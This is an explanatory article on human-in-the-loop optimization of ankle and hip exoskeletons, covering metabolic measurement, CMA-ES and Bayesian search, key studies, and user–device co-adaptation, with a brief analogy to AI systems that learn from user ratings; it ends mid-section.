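# What human-in-the-loop exoskeleton optimization teaches about AI systems and users that adapt to each other

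## Exoskeletons, human-in-the-loop optimization and co-adaptation

An exoskeleton is a wearable device that applies forces to the body. Engineers build them for people with weak or injured legs, workers with strenuous jobs, and healthy people who want to walk further with less effort. The best-studied ones sit at the ankle or hip and help people walk. In a typical ankle device, a cuff holds the shin, a frame holds the shoe, and a hinge joins the two. Late in each step, a motor pulls a cable that turns the foot downward against the ground (plantarflexion), doing some of the pushing-off that the calf muscles would otherwise do. Engineers report the turning force about the joint, called torque, in newton metres, often per kilogram of the wearer's body mass.

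In many laboratories, the exoskeleton's motor sits beside the treadmill, and the user wears only a light frame on the leg. Sawicki, Beck and colleagues (2020) say in their review, *The exoskeleton expansion*, that this setup has sped up research because one rig can imitate many devices, so researchers don't have to build a new prototype for each idea.

The exoskeleton's software follows a control law, a rule that sets how much torque the device applies at each moment of the stride. Researchers measure the stride from 0%, when one heel lands, to 100%, when the same heel lands again. In most tuning experiments, the torque depends only on this percentage, and a few numbers, such as the height and timing of the peak, define the whole torque curve. Other control laws follow the electrical activity of a muscle or the angle of a joint. Slade, Atkeson and colleagues (2024), in *On human-in-the-loop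 optimization of human–robot interaction*, report that experimenters have tuned as many as 22 such numbers at once.

### Why good assistance was hard to predict

Setting those numbers well proved difficult. In the early 2000s, researchers began trying in earnest to build a device that would let people walk using less energy than they would without it. According to Sawicki and colleagues, nobody succeeded until 2013, and some portable devices from that period increased the energy people used to walk by 10 to 60%.

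The device that finally reduced the wearer's energy use was a simple hinged frame on each ankle with an air-driven artificial muscle. Malcolm, Derave and colleagues (2013), in *A Simple Exoskeleton That Assists Plantarflexion Can Reduce the Metabolic Cost*, varied only when the artificial muscle began to pull. They tried starting points at roughly 13, 23, 34, 43 and 54% of the stride, and always stopped the pull when the toe left the ground. Energy use was lowest with a start at 43% and rose as the start moved earlier or later. The wearer's own calf muscles switch on at around 15%, so an engineer who copied the body would have started the pull far too early. The later start probably worked better because the calf muscles spend the first part of the step lengthening under load and absorbing energy, whereas the exoskeleton forced the foot down.

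Theory was a better guide to timing than imitation. The biomechanist Arthur Kuo had predicted from a simple mathematical model that a push just before the opposite heel lands (at 50%) would be the most efficient, and the result agreed. But a model that gets one timing right does not determine the rest of a control law, such as how strongly the device should assist. In *Impact of elastic ankle exoskeleton stiffness on neuromechanics and energetics*, Nuckols and Sawicki (2020) fitted ankle exoskeletons with springs and found that stiffer ones, which assist more, were not better. The calf muscle under the device worked less, but other lower-leg muscles worked harder, and past a certain stiffness these side effects cancelled the benefit.

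Control laws can also be designed in detailed computer simulations of muscles and bones, which are quick and inexpensive and can vary many things at once. Franks, Bianco and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Simulated Assistance Strategies on a Hip-Knee-Ankle Exoskeleton*, tried a control law designed this way on a real person, and Slade and colleagues cite the result as an example of what simulation gets wrong. Slade and colleagues see the nervous system as the main gap: a simulation can represent a leg fairly well and still fail to predict how the wearer will respond when a machine starts pulling on it. Steven Collins, one of the engineers behind the method described below, made a similar point about human subjects in 2017: "we just haven't been able to guess how they will respond" (quoted in Kulick (2017), *Carnegie Mellon Develops Landmark Achievement in Walking Technology*). One fixed control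 law can also help some wearers much more than others, an observation that Ding, Kim and colleagues (2018) start from in *Human-in-the-loop optimization of hip assistance with a soft exosuit during walking*.

That left trial and error, with experts tuning devices by hand, slowly and with unreliable results. *Body-In-The-Loop* (Felt, Selinger and colleagues, 2015) shows why systematically testing every combination of settings takes too long. Testing one parameter at five values takes half an hour, since each value needs about six minutes of walking. Two parameters at five values each make 25 combinations and take two and a half hours. One powered ankle prosthesis of the time had 11 parameters, which would take more than 500 years of continuous walking to test at the same rate.

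### The loop

Human-in-the-loop optimization searches for a control law without a model of the person or a trial of every option. A computer sets the device to one candidate control law, and the person walks with it while instruments measure the objective, which is the quantity to be raised or lowered. An algorithm compares the measurement with earlier ones and picks the next candidate. The cycle repeats until time runs out or the settings stop changing much.

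For walking, the usual objective is metabolic cost, the energy the body uses to walk, in watts per kilogram of body mass. Researchers estimate it from the oxygen a person breathes in and the carbon dioxide they breathe out, and usually subtract the cost of standing still. It is a good measure of effort and an awkward one to optimize. A reading comes only once per breath, or about every three seconds. Breaths vary in volume, so the readings are noisy. They also lag behind the body, and Felt and colleagues describe the lag with one equation:

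$$y_i = \left(1-\frac{h_i}{\tau}\right)y_{i-1} + \frac{h_i}{\tau}\,x_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the reading at breath $i$, $x_i$ is the energy the body is actually using then, $h_i$ is the number of seconds since the last breath, and $\tau$ is a time constant that varies between people. In earlier experiments, $\tau$ averaged 42 seconds. With a breath every three seconds, each new reading then closes about 7% of the gap between the last reading and the true value, and a minute after a change of setting, the readings still lack nearly a quarter of the difference. Researchers traditionally wait three minutes and then average the readings over three more. A faster method is to fit the equation to the early breaths and calculate the value at which the readings will settle.

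Researchers mostly use two search methods to choose which settings to test next. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) tests a batch of settings, ranks them, and draws the next batch around the best. Bayesian optimization builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the objective and uses it to choose the next test. Both can handle noisy measurements. Slade and colleagues say it is still unclear which will do better on a new problem, though the computing load of Bayesian optimization grows quickly, making it hard to use beyond about 20 parameters.

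In a sound experiment, the experimenters retest the algorithm's final settings after the search. They cannot report the best reading from the search as the result, because the best of many noisy readings is partly luck. If ten settings all had zero benefit, the highest of their ten readings would still average about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise above zero.

### What a percentage is measured against

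Reports of these experiments usually give the benefit as a percentage reduction in metabolic cost. This figure means little unless the reader knows the baseline for comparison. One common baseline is the zero-torque condition, in which the person walks in the device without assistance. The other is walking in normal shoes, with no device.

Malcolm and colleagues found that their best setting reduced energy use during walking by 17% compared with wearing the device unpowered, but the same assistance saved only 6% compared with ordinary running shoes. Wearing the unpowered device raised metabolic rate from 3.25 to 3.72 watts per kilogram, and most of the savings from the artificial muscles offset that increase. (The two comparisons used overlapping groups of eight people, so this arithmetic is approximate.) *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* (Lakmazaheri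 et al., 2024) found a similar gap in older adults. Tuned assistance cut energy use by 19% compared with zero torque. Compared with normal shoes, the average saving was 13%, but people varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant.

Both baselines are legitimate. In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) compared a portable exoskeleton with normal shoes, because a person deciding whether to wear one wants to know the net benefit. For a laboratory rig they used zero torque as the baseline, which separates the effect of the assistance from the burden of hardware that nobody would wear outside. A zero-torque figure is misleading if a reader takes it for a net benefit.

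Comparing a tuned device with generic assistance, which applies one fixed control law to everyone, also helps show whether tuning is worthwhile. A tuned device can beat both zero torque and normal shoes by a wide margin and still do no better than a good generic one. In that case, the search found something useful, but personalizing it added nothing.

### From one parameter to many

The first searches of this kind tuned a single number. Felt and colleagues used a metronome instead of an exoskeleton, and tuned the step rate at which eight people walked on a treadmill. Measuring energy use at 11 step rates with the traditional method took 66 minutes of walking. Sweeping the beat steadily across the same range, and using the lag equation to estimate the true energy use, took eight minutes. On average, the traditional method missed each person's preferred step rate by 3.4% and the sweep missed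 it by 3.9%, so the faster method was nearly as accurate. Koller, Gates and colleagues (2016), in *'Body-in-the-Loop' Optimization of Assistive Robotic Devices*, then let an algorithm choose when a pair of ankle exoskeletons began to push. In 2017 an ankle exoskeleton study extended the search to several parameters at once, with large energy savings, and work on hips, artificial legs, running shoes and retinal implants followed. In late 2026, *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treated human-in-the-loop optimization as one of two main ways to fit a device to its wearer. The other is to transfer what a model has learned from some people to new ones.

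### A target that moves

In the metronome experiment, Felt and colleagues had no independent way of knowing which step rate used the least energy for each person, so they used the rate the person chose when left alone. Earlier research had shown that people settle close to the energy minimum without any help. The walker is therefore already searching for that minimum, and adding an optimizer to the device introduces a second search.

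In co-adaptation, the device and the user change at the same time, each in response to the other. Ordinary optimization assumes that each setting $p$ has an unknown but fixed cost $c(p)$ and searches for the setting with the lowest cost, so early and late measurements are equally useful. When the user is learning, the cost becomes $c(p, u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the way the person walks at time $t$, which depends on practice and on the settings the person has already met. Old measurements therefore become less reliable. A mediocre setting tested late can look better than a good one tested early because the walker has improved in between, and more averaging will not remove this error. The best setting for a beginner may also be wrong for the same person a week later. CMA-ES is partly protected from outdated measurements because it relies mainly on the ranking of recent tests.

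How much this matters depends on how long people keep changing. Slade and colleagues describe adjustments that take seconds or hours, and signs of change in the muscles over days. Malcolm and colleagues gave their walkers about five minutes to get used to the exoskeleton. They thought that was probably enough for a device with well-timed assistance, but acknowledged that it could be a limitation. They cited a study of a spring-driven exoskeleton in which energy use was still falling after each of four days of training. Their 6% figure may therefore be too low.

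The two searches may also have different goals. A walker may care about balance or pain while the algorithm optimizes only oxygen use. If both adapt at similar speeds, they may reach an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its own behaviour, given how the other responds. That equilibrium can be a poor one for the person. The pair can also oscillate, or drift ever further from anything useful. Slade and colleagues mention that people fell into consistent but strange gaits on treadmills that quickly enforced an unusual link between walking speed and step rate.

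### Four questions

Any user and system that adapt to each other raise four questions. One is whether they converge, meaning that they reach a point after which further search or practice brings no material change. The settings, the user and the benefit can each converge at a different time. Most experiments stop after a preset period, so the settings may have leveled off while the person was still learning.

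User drift is lasting change in a person's skill, behaviour or preferences during use of an adaptive system. It can be helpful, as when a walker learns to take advantage of an exoskeleton, or harmful, as it would be if the walker's muscles weakened from relying on it. A two-hour session could not reveal that weakening.

Users also cannot perceive some of the outcomes that matter, such as their own oxygen consumption. Measuring it requires a mask, which nobody wants to wear outside the laboratory, so designers use a surrogate measure, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. Surrogates can fail badly when they are optimized. The mechanical power that an exoskeleton delivers may go along with lower energy use, but Slade and colleagues warn that the settings with the most power are not the ones with the lowest energy use. For some outcomes, designers have hardly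 anything to optimize. For example, researchers have no agreed measure of balance that could guide a device meant to prevent falls.

Finally, the search needs safety limits, because an algorithm that explores will try bad settings on a person who is walking. Designers can restrict the range of settings beforehand. A narrower range makes the search shorter as well as safer, but it may exclude the settings that would have suited an unusual wearer best.

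The same questions arise for AI systems that learn from the people who use them. Developers train chat assistants on users' ratings, while users learn what to ask and how far to trust the answers. Recommendation feeds and assistants that remember past conversations adjust to one person while that person adjusts to them. Slade and colleagues extend their method only to machines such as social robots, educational robots and vehicles that share control with a driver, so applying it to software is an analogy. The analogy is weakest in how the user's response is measured, because a breathing mask can measure effort the walker doesn't notice, while a rating includes only what the user noticed and chose to report.

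## The 2017 ankle exoskeleton study: tuning assistance from measured breath

Zhang, Fiers and colleagues (2017) extended the search from one parameter to four. In *Human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, they put a motor-driven exoskeleton on one ankle and used CMA-ES to adjust the torque curve while the person walked on a treadmill. Peak torque set the height of the curve, and peak time set when in the stride the torque peaked. Rise time and fall time were the shares of the stride over which the torque built up and died away. With a peak at 50% of the stride, a rise time of 25% and a fall time of 10%, the device starts to pull at 25% and stops at 60%, around when the toe leaves the ground.

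These four numbers probably don't matter equally. Martin and Collins (2026), in *Improving CMA-ES convergence speed, efficiency, and reliability in noisy robot optimization problems*, reduced the study's findings to a rough formula for metabolic cost. In that formula, varying peak torque or peak time across its whole range changes metabolic cost about 150 times as much as varying rise time does. If the formula is even roughly right, most of the benefit depended on finding the right peak torque and peak time.

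### Estimating energy use from two minutes of breath

Breathing lags behind the muscles for several reasons. A muscle powers the first seconds of extra work with energy stored in its cells, and its oxygen use rises gradually. The blood then takes time to carry the change to the lungs. Exhaled carbon dioxide changes even more slowly because the blood and tissues store a lot of it.

At the traditional six minutes per control law, the 32 control laws of a typical search would have taken more than three hours of walking. Zhang and colleagues gave each one two minutes and estimated where the readings would have settled. If the body's true energy use $x$ stays constant after a change of control law, the lag equation has a simple solution:

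$$y(t) = x + (y_0 - x)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here $y_0$ is the reading at the moment of the change and $t$ is the time since then in seconds. Ding and colleagues, who used the same kind of fit a year later, set $\tau$ to 42 seconds for everyone. With $\tau$ fixed, the only unknowns are $y_0$ and $x$, and a least-squares fit finds the values whose curve passes closest to the 40 or so breaths.

Suppose someone uses energy at 3.5 watts per kilogram under one control law, then switches to another that lowers the rate to 3.0. After two minutes, the readings have fallen to about 3.03, but their average over those two minutes is about 3.17 because it includes a third of the original difference. A plain average would therefore make a control law look worse if it came after a bad one, and the fit removes that bias.

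In exchange, the estimate is noisier, since it is extrapolated from incomplete data. Martin and Collins compared estimates from shorter stretches of 88 six-minute trials in the 2017 study with the full-trial values. The error had a standard deviation of 34.2% after half a minute and 0.4% after five and a half. The second figure understates the error, because five and a half minutes make up most of the trial used for comparison, and Martin and Collins added 3% background noise in their own simulations. Ding and colleagues cite an average error of 4% for two-minute estimates, from the 2017 work. The fit also assumes that $x$ stays constant for those two minutes, which isn't quite true of a person who is still learning to walk with the device.

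### One generation of CMA-ES

The standard size of a CMA-ES batch, or generation, is $4 + \lfloor 3 \ln n \rfloor$ for $n$ parameters, which gives eight control laws for four parameters. A later running experiment, *Characterizing the relationship between peak assistance torque and metabolic cost reduction*, tuned three parameters and so tested seven control laws at a time.

The algorithm draws each batch from a bell-shaped cloud of possible settings:

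$$x_i \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

The mean $m$ is the centre of the cloud and the current best guess. The step size $\sigma$ sets how widely the cloud spreads, and the covariance matrix $C$ sets its shape, including which parameters tend to vary together. Experimenters usually make the centre one of the eight candidates.

Some invented numbers show how a generation works. The centre starts at a peak torque of 0.50 newton metres per kilogram, a peak time of 48%, a rise time of 25% and a fall time of 10%. The person walks for two minutes with each control law, and the computer sorts the eight by estimated metabolic cost:

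| Rank | Peak torque (Nm/kg) | Peak time (%) | Rise time (%) | Fall time (%) | Estimated cost (W/kg) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 51 | 28 | 9 | 2.61 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 52 | 22 | 8 | 2.68 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 47 | 26 | 11 | 2.74 | 0.14 |
| 4 (old centre) | 0.50 | 48 | 25 | 10 | 2.80 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 2.87 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 43 | 21 | 12 | 2.95 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 46 | 24 | 9 | 3.02 | 0 |
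| 8 | 0.38 | 42 | 27 | 13 | 3.10 | 0 |

The new centre is the weighted mean of the best four. For peak torque that is 0.53 × 0.72 + 0.29 × 0.60 + 0.14 × 0.66 + 0.04 × 0.50, or about 0.67. The same weights give a peak time of 50.6%, a rise time of 25.9% and a fall time of 9.0%. After 16 minutes of walking, the best guess is a stronger and later push than before.

CMA-ES also reshapes the cloud. The winners mostly had more torque and a later peak than the old centre, so CMA-ES stretches the cloud a little in that direction, and the next batch will contain more candidates with both. Most of the old shape carries over, which keeps one lucky batch from distorting it badly. The step size $\sigma$ depends on the centre's last several moves. If they point the same way, the steps have been too short and $\sigma$ grows. If they cancel out, the centre is probably moving around a good spot, and $\sigma$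 shrinks so that the next candidates are closer together.

### Noise and a walker who improves

The update uses only the order of the eight readings. If a few odd breaths had given the best candidate a reading of 1.90 instead of 2.61, the new centre would be the same. A method that used the size of the readings would have moved the centre sharply toward that candidate.

The order is unreliable. Neighbours in the table differ by about 0.07 watts per kilogram, and a 4% error is about 0.11, so noise would put two neighbours in the wrong order about one time in three. But the best and the worst would almost never swap places, and because the new centre is an average of several good candidates, it still moves in roughly the right direction.

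Ranking also helps when the person is changing. If practice lowers the metabolic rate under every control law by 0.3 between one generation and the next, the ranks within the new generation stay the same. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* gives this as a reason for choosing CMA-ES, which it says uses no information from earlier generations. That claim is slightly too strong, because CMA-ES ranks measurements only within a generation, but earlier tests still influence the centre, step size and shape of the cloud.

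This protection is incomplete because a generation lasts 16 minutes, and a beginner can improve noticeably in that time. An improvement of 0.1 watts per kilogram between the first and last candidates is more than the typical gap between neighbours in the table, so later candidates would rank higher than they should. Practice may also help with some control laws more than others. That would change their true ranks, and the search would tend to follow the laws the person has become good at using.

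Fitting a quadratic surface to the measurements and moving straight to its lowest point failed, though it looks quicker. A full quadratic in four parameters has 15 coefficients, so a single generation of eight measurements can't determine it. The experimenter has to pool at least two generations, and by then the person has changed. Noise can also throw the estimate far off. Along one parameter $p$, the surface is $a + bp + cp^2$ and its lowest point is at $-b/2c$. Near a good setting the true curve is shallow, so $c$ is small and easy to misjudge. Halving $c$ by mistake doubles the estimated distance to the optimum, and if noise flips the sign of $c$, the formula gives a peak instead of a lowest point. Ding and colleagues had only two parameters, and the quadratics they fitted to their first ten trials still put the optimum in unreasonable places.

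### What eleven people gained

Zhang and colleagues ran the search on 11 people. Most walked for 64 minutes, or four generations. Ding and colleagues give the average as 83 minutes, so a few people must have walked much longer. Two searches apparently got stuck in local minima, which are settings better than any similar ones but worse than some more distant alternative. This is hard to confirm because a noisy ranking or a walker who has settled into a poor habit could produce much the same result.

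In separate trials after the search, the tuned torque reduced metabolic energy use by an average of 24.2% compared with zero torque, with a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points between people. The authors estimated the reduction compared with normal shoes at roughly 14%. These figures imply that wearing the device without assistance raised the energy used in walking by about 13%, which the motor had to offset before it could save any energy compared with normal shoes.

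Tuned assistance was also 5.8% better than static assistance, which used a fixed torque curve. This implies that the fixed curve would have saved between 18 and 20% compared with zero torque, or at least three quarters of the 24.2% that the tuned one saved. Martin and Collins use a similar round figure, 80%, which they take from a later study of training. Most of the saving therefore came from strong, well-timed torque that would help many people, and a smaller part came from fitting it to the individual.

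For slow walking, the best control law the search found was to provide almost no assistance. An engineer who assumed that a strong, late push always helps would have made slow walking harder. The search compared measurements instead, and it could find this answer because its range extended down to very low torque. If the designers had required a minimum level of assistance, the optimizer would have returned the least harmful assistance, and nobody would have learned that the person was better off without it.

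As a convergence check, eight people went through four more generations, about another hour of walking, and gained nothing further. This test was stronger than most later studies have run, and its result is fair evidence that the first four generations were enough for this algorithm in this setting.

It can't show that the settings were the best available, since a search stuck in a local minimum also stops improving. A gain of 1 or 2% could easily have gone unnoticed with eight people. Ding and colleagues warn that during long walks, fatigue and drift in the heart and lungs distort metabolic readings. One of their participants used 32.4% more energy walking in ordinary clothes at the end of the session than at the start. Fatigue could also have hidden a small improvement in the ankle study. An extra hour is also too short to reveal much about learning that takes days.

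### Bayesian optimization at the hip

CMA-ES discards most of its measurements, which is hard to accept when each one takes two minutes of someone's effort. Bayesian optimization keeps them all. *Human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization of wearable device parameters* (Kim, 2017), from Conor Walsh's group, had tested it on step rate, where it needed half the time of gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a setting in the direction that lowers the measured value.

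Ding and colleagues then applied it to a soft exosuit, a textile garment with a cable that pulls the thigh backward. They fixed the peak force at 30% of body weight and tuned only when the pull peaked and when it ended. The computer first tested six preset pairs of timings, then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the wearer's energy use $\mu$ at each untested setting, with an uncertainty $s$. The model assumes that similar timings lead to similar energy use, so each measurement also changes the predictions for nearby timings.

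To choose the next test, the computer calculated each setting's expected improvement over the best predicted cost so far, $f_{\text{best}}$:

$$EI = (f_{\text{best}} - \mu)\,\Phi(u) + s\,\varphi(u), \qquad u = \frac{f_{\text{best}} - \mu}{s}$$

$\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions. For example, a setting predicted to be 0.05 better than the current best, with an uncertainty of 0.02, has an expected improvement of 0.050. Another setting, predicted to be 0.05 worse than the current best but with an uncertainty of 0.20, has an expected improvement of 0.057. The computer tests the second setting because its greater uncertainty means it might turn out to be much better.

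Eight men each walked for 40 minutes, trying 20 settings. In a later analysis, Ding and colleagues found that the searches had converged after an average of 21.4 minutes. They counted a search as converged once the estimated benefit had changed by less than 4% twice in a row and the model's parameters had steadied. The tuned suit cut metabolic rate by an average of 17.4%, from 2.75 watts per kilogram when walking without the suit to 2.27 with it. That average excludes the man who tired, and the other seven had reductions of between 6.7 and 33.9%.

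Bayesian optimization's 21 minutes can't be compared directly with the 64 or 83 minutes, because it tuned two parameters instead of four, on a different joint, and the 21 minutes was identified afterward from a 40-minute session. The energy savings are just as hard to compare, because one baseline is walking without the device and the other is walking with it at zero torque.

The best timings differed between people, and Ding and colleagues read this as support for individual tuning. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the optima lay on the edge of the permitted range, and three people had the same one, with the latest peak and the latest end allowed. The true optima may have been outside the range, which the researchers had kept narrow out of caution and because the suit's speed was limited. Ding and colleagues did calculate from the fitted models that one man's best timings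 would probably not be best for another, but nobody walked with another man's settings or with a generic control law.

All eight had also worn the suit at least twice before. Ding and colleagues chose experienced users to keep adaptation small, because the model gives a reading from minute 2 the same weight as one from minute 40. They say the method would need some form of "data forgetting" for people who are still adapting.

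In *Using Dynamic Bayesian Optimization to Induce Desired Effects*, Kim, Chishty and Sergi tested one such form on simulated learners. They multiplied the model's usual measure of similarity between two tests by $(1-\alpha)^{|t-t'|}$, where $|t-t'|$ is the number of trials between them. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the similarity between tests 20 trials apart falls to about 36% of its usual value. This version never did worse than the ordinary one and generally did better after enough trials, sooner when the simulated person changed faster. But the algorithm needs many trials to tell learning from noise. Some simulations ran to 200 trials, which would take almost seven hours of walking at two minutes each.

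### Comparing the algorithms

Comparing Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES fairly on people would be slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use simulated walkers. *Simulating human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance to compare optimization algorithm performance* (Kutulakos and Slade, 2024) fits a statistical model to existing exoskeleton data and lets the algorithms query it in place of a person. It simulates an expert, a novice who is still adapting, and an expert whose exoskeleton has up to 20 parameters to tune. According to Martin and Collins's summary, CMA-ES performs better relative to Bayesian optimization as the problem becomes more complex.

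Simulated walkers don't get tired, so it is easy to run more evaluations in simulation than a person could complete. *Optimizing hip exoskeleton assistance pattern based on machine learning and simulation algorithms* compared seven search methods on two parameters and allowed each 200 evaluations per run as a realistic limit. With breath measurements, 200 evaluations would again take close to seven hours.

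Martin and Collins's 2026 comparison is more useful because it counts simulated walking time instead. They also changed CMA-ES so that measurement time varies between candidates. Two candidates with nearly identical settings probably score nearly the same, so ranking them takes a long measurement, while a candidate far from all the others needs only a short one. Their version aims to measure long enough that the expected difference between neighbours is 1.3 times the noise, which puts two neighbours in the right order about nine times in ten. In practice, measurements start short and lengthen as the candidates approach the optimum.

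They ran the algorithms on four artificial cost landscapes and counted a run as converged once its best estimate came within 5% of the true minimum and stayed there. On the ankle formula, the best fixed measuring time for ordinary CMA-ES was four minutes, twice as long as Zhang and colleagues had used. The adaptive version converged 24 to 65% faster than ordinary CMA-ES did with the best fixed time for each landscape, but the difference was not statistically significant on one of the four.

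Bayesian optimization was faster still on the two simple landscapes, where each parameter has a separate effect and there is only one minimum. On the ankle formula, it took 71% less time than adaptive CMA-ES, and 99% of its runs converged. It did worse on the other two landscapes. When parameters interacted, it reached 90% convergence at only one of the measuring times tested. On the landscape with many local minima, at most 42% of its runs converged, and its average times were about six times as long as those of adaptive CMA-ES, which almost always converged. Martin and Collins point out that they gave their own algorithm a correct model of the noise and Bayesian optimization a simpler one, which may have put Bayesian optimization at a disadvantage.

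The choice between Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES depends on the shape of the real landscape, which nobody has mapped well for people in exoskeletons. Martin and Collins made their ankle formula simple, but two people apparently got stuck in 2017, which hints that some human landscapes have more than one minimum. With two or three parameters and an experienced user, Bayesian optimization looks like the better choice. CMA-ES is more cautious for a larger search or a beginner, though the argument for using it with beginners comes mainly from how the algorithm works, since none of the four landscapes changed over time.

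Martin and Collins also tried the adaptive version on one person, a 26-year-old man with an exoskeleton on each ankle. His metabolic cost fell by 42% compared with zero torque, close to the 39% they had expected from earlier work. They calculated that they would need 71 such runs to show an advantage over ordinary CMA-ES in people.

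## Users who keep learning: the 2021 training study

Ding and colleagues chose experienced users so that learning would not affect their results. In *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, Poggensee and Collins (2021) instead recruited people who had never worn an exoskeleton. They had each person walk for about nine hours, which took roughly 29 hours in the laboratory with setup and breaks. They wanted to know how much of the benefit comes from practice, how much from tuning, and how long people keep improving.

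### Three kinds of practice

Fifteen healthy adults, with an average age of 24, walked on a treadmill at 1.25 metres per second with a motor-driven exoskeleton on each ankle. The torque curve was set by the same four numbers as in the 2017 study. The experimenters told the participants only to walk comfortably and to "let the device do the work for you."

The first day was a pre-test. Each person walked for six minutes at a time, twice in normal shoes, twice with zero torque and twice with generic assistance. The generic torque curve was the average of the settings an optimizer had found for ten people in a two-day pilot. It peaked at 0.54 newton metres per kilogram, 52.9% of the way through the stride. Five training days followed, each with 72 minutes of practice and then the same tests.

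Participants were randomly assigned to three groups of five, which practised differently. In the continued optimization group, CMA-ES searched for better settings throughout, and each day's search began where the last had stopped. Over 20 generations, the control laws became more alike as the search converged. The static group practised only with the generic curve. They heard a sound every two minutes, as if the control law had changed, so that they wouldn't know which group they were in. The re-optimization group had the same kind of search, but it restarted from the same settings every day, so these people still experienced a wide range of control laws on the last day.

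In both groups with a search, each generation began with two minutes of generic assistance. The generic assistance curve never changed, so a lasting fall in its metabolic cost had to come from changes in the user. In the earlier notation, repeating this measurement holds $p$ fixed in $c(p, u_t)$ and tracks the effect of $u_t$ alone.

### Where the 39% came from

At the pre-test, generic assistance cut metabolic energy use by an average of 10% compared with zero torque. The standard deviation was 11 percentage points, and some people used more energy with the assistance than without it. Walking in normal shoes took about 17% less energy than walking in the device with zero torque, so the average novice would have used less energy without the device.

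Five days later, the same generic curve saved the continued optimization group 31%, and their own tuned settings saved them 39%. The groups compare as follows, with all savings measured against zero torque:

| Group | Saving with generic assistance after training | Saving with own tuned settings after training | Practice needed to reach expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued optimization | 30.6% | 39.3% | 131 minutes |
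| Static | 28.2% | none tuned | 218 minutes |
| Re-optimization | 17.5% | 11.6% | 81 minutes, but at a poorer level |

Poggensee and Collins accordingly split the 39% into about 10 points that were present before training, 20 that came from training, and 9 that came from customization. Training therefore contributed about twice as much as customization. If the gap between normal shoes and zero torque was the same at the end as at the start, the net saving compared with normal shoes was a little over a quarter.

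The split is approximate, partly because the 10 points are an average over all fifteen people and the other figures come from five. The training share may also be too low, because people needed about 27 minutes to get used to walking in the unpowered device. The zero-torque baseline was therefore probably too high on the first day, which made the early saving look larger than it was.

The nine points for customization are less certain. The five tuned curves were similar, peaking on average at 0.68 newton metres per kilogram, well above the generic 0.54, and slightly later in the stride. Some of the nine points probably came from a stronger, later push that would have suited all five people. The generic curve was an average from near-beginners with two days' experience. To isolate the value of personal tuning, experimenters would need to compare each trained user's settings with a generic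 curve made from other trained users. Of the four settings, rise time differed most between people, and Poggensee and Collins couldn't tell whether people needed different rise times or whether rise time hardly mattered. Rise time has almost no effect in the formula that Martin and Collins took from the 2017 study, which makes the second explanation more likely.

### When does a user count as trained?

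To time the learning, Poggensee and Collins fitted an exponential curve to the metabolic cost of generic assistance:

$$\eta = a + a_0\,e^{-\omega t}$$

Here $\eta$ is the metabolic cost and $t$ is the number of minutes a person has walked with assistance. The cost starts at $a + a_0$ and eventually settles at $a$, and $\omega$ sets how fast it falls. A group counted as expert once its fitted curve came within 5% of $a$.

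Suppose a beginner uses 3.00 watts per kilogram and will eventually settle at 2.25, so that $a_0$ is 0.75. The threshold for expertise is then 2.36. If $\omega$ is 0.0174 per minute, the remaining gap halves every 40 minutes. Energy use falls to 2.63 after 40 minutes, 2.44 after 80, and 2.36 after 109. About 15% of the original gap is still left then, so an "expert" in this sense can still improve a little. Someone who starts at 2.45 and learns at the same rate crosses the threshold sooner, after 33 minutes.

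Pooling the real data from all fifteen people gave 109 minutes. Earlier studies of adaptation had put the figure between 18 and 90 minutes. Poggensee and Collins suspect that some of those experiments ended too soon, because fitting a curve to data with little or no plateau tends to misplace the plateau. The pooled figure is lower than those for the continued optimization and static groups, presumably because it includes the re-optimization group, whose energy use levelled off early without falling very far.

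The continued optimization group reached expertise in 131 minutes and the static group in 218. Poggensee and Collins report an extremely small p-value for this difference, but it overstates the evidence. To get a range for each group, they refitted the curve to reshuffled data up to 10,000 times, and the significance test compared these refits, even though each group had only five people. The middle half of the refits ran from 107 to 160 minutes for continued optimization and from 143 to 358 for static training, so the two ranges overlap. Varied practice may well have been faster, but the unchanging device trained its users about as well in the end, since the two groups finished at 2.27 and 2.25 watts per kilogram with generic assistance.

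### Three timescales

The device's settings and the user adapted at very different speeds. Rise time and fall time came within 5% of their final values in less than one generation, and peak time took two generations, or 36 minutes. The user took 131 minutes to master the generic curve and an estimated 330 minutes to get the full benefit of the tuned one, though the second figure also includes changes in the device.

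Peak torque was still rising when the experiment ended. It started at 0.55 newton metres per kilogram and averaged 0.68 after 20 generations. The fitted curve projected that it would reach 1.02 after 106 generations, or about 32 hours of walking. That projection is good evidence that torque had not settled, but the number of generations is a rough estimate. It extends the curve to more than five times the length of the data, and the middle half of the refits ranged from 28 to 108 generations. Peak timing converged quickly, but this may be partly because the experimenters had limited its range for comfort, and the final peak times lay near the edge of that range.

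The most likely reason for the slow rise in torque is that the best torque depends on the user's skill, so the optimizer had to keep adjusting as the person improved. At first, people felt that even the generic curve pushed too hard, but by the end they were more comfortable with it. Their hip muscles may have grown stronger, or they may have learned to anticipate the push better. Poggensee and Collins doubt that starting the search at a higher torque would have saved time, because novices often can't accept that much.

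This changes how to read the convergence check in the 2017 study, in which eight people walked for another hour and gained nothing. At the pace of the 2021 experiment, the four extra generations in that hour would have raised peak torque by about 0.03 newton metres per kilogram, and the resulting energy saving would have been too small to detect in eight people. The check therefore could not show whether the search had finished or was still slowly adjusting to users who were learning.

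### Why constant change held people back

The re-optimization group benefited less from the generic curve than the other groups did, and even less from settings chosen for them that same day. Some of them improved in the first few days and then returned to their starting level.

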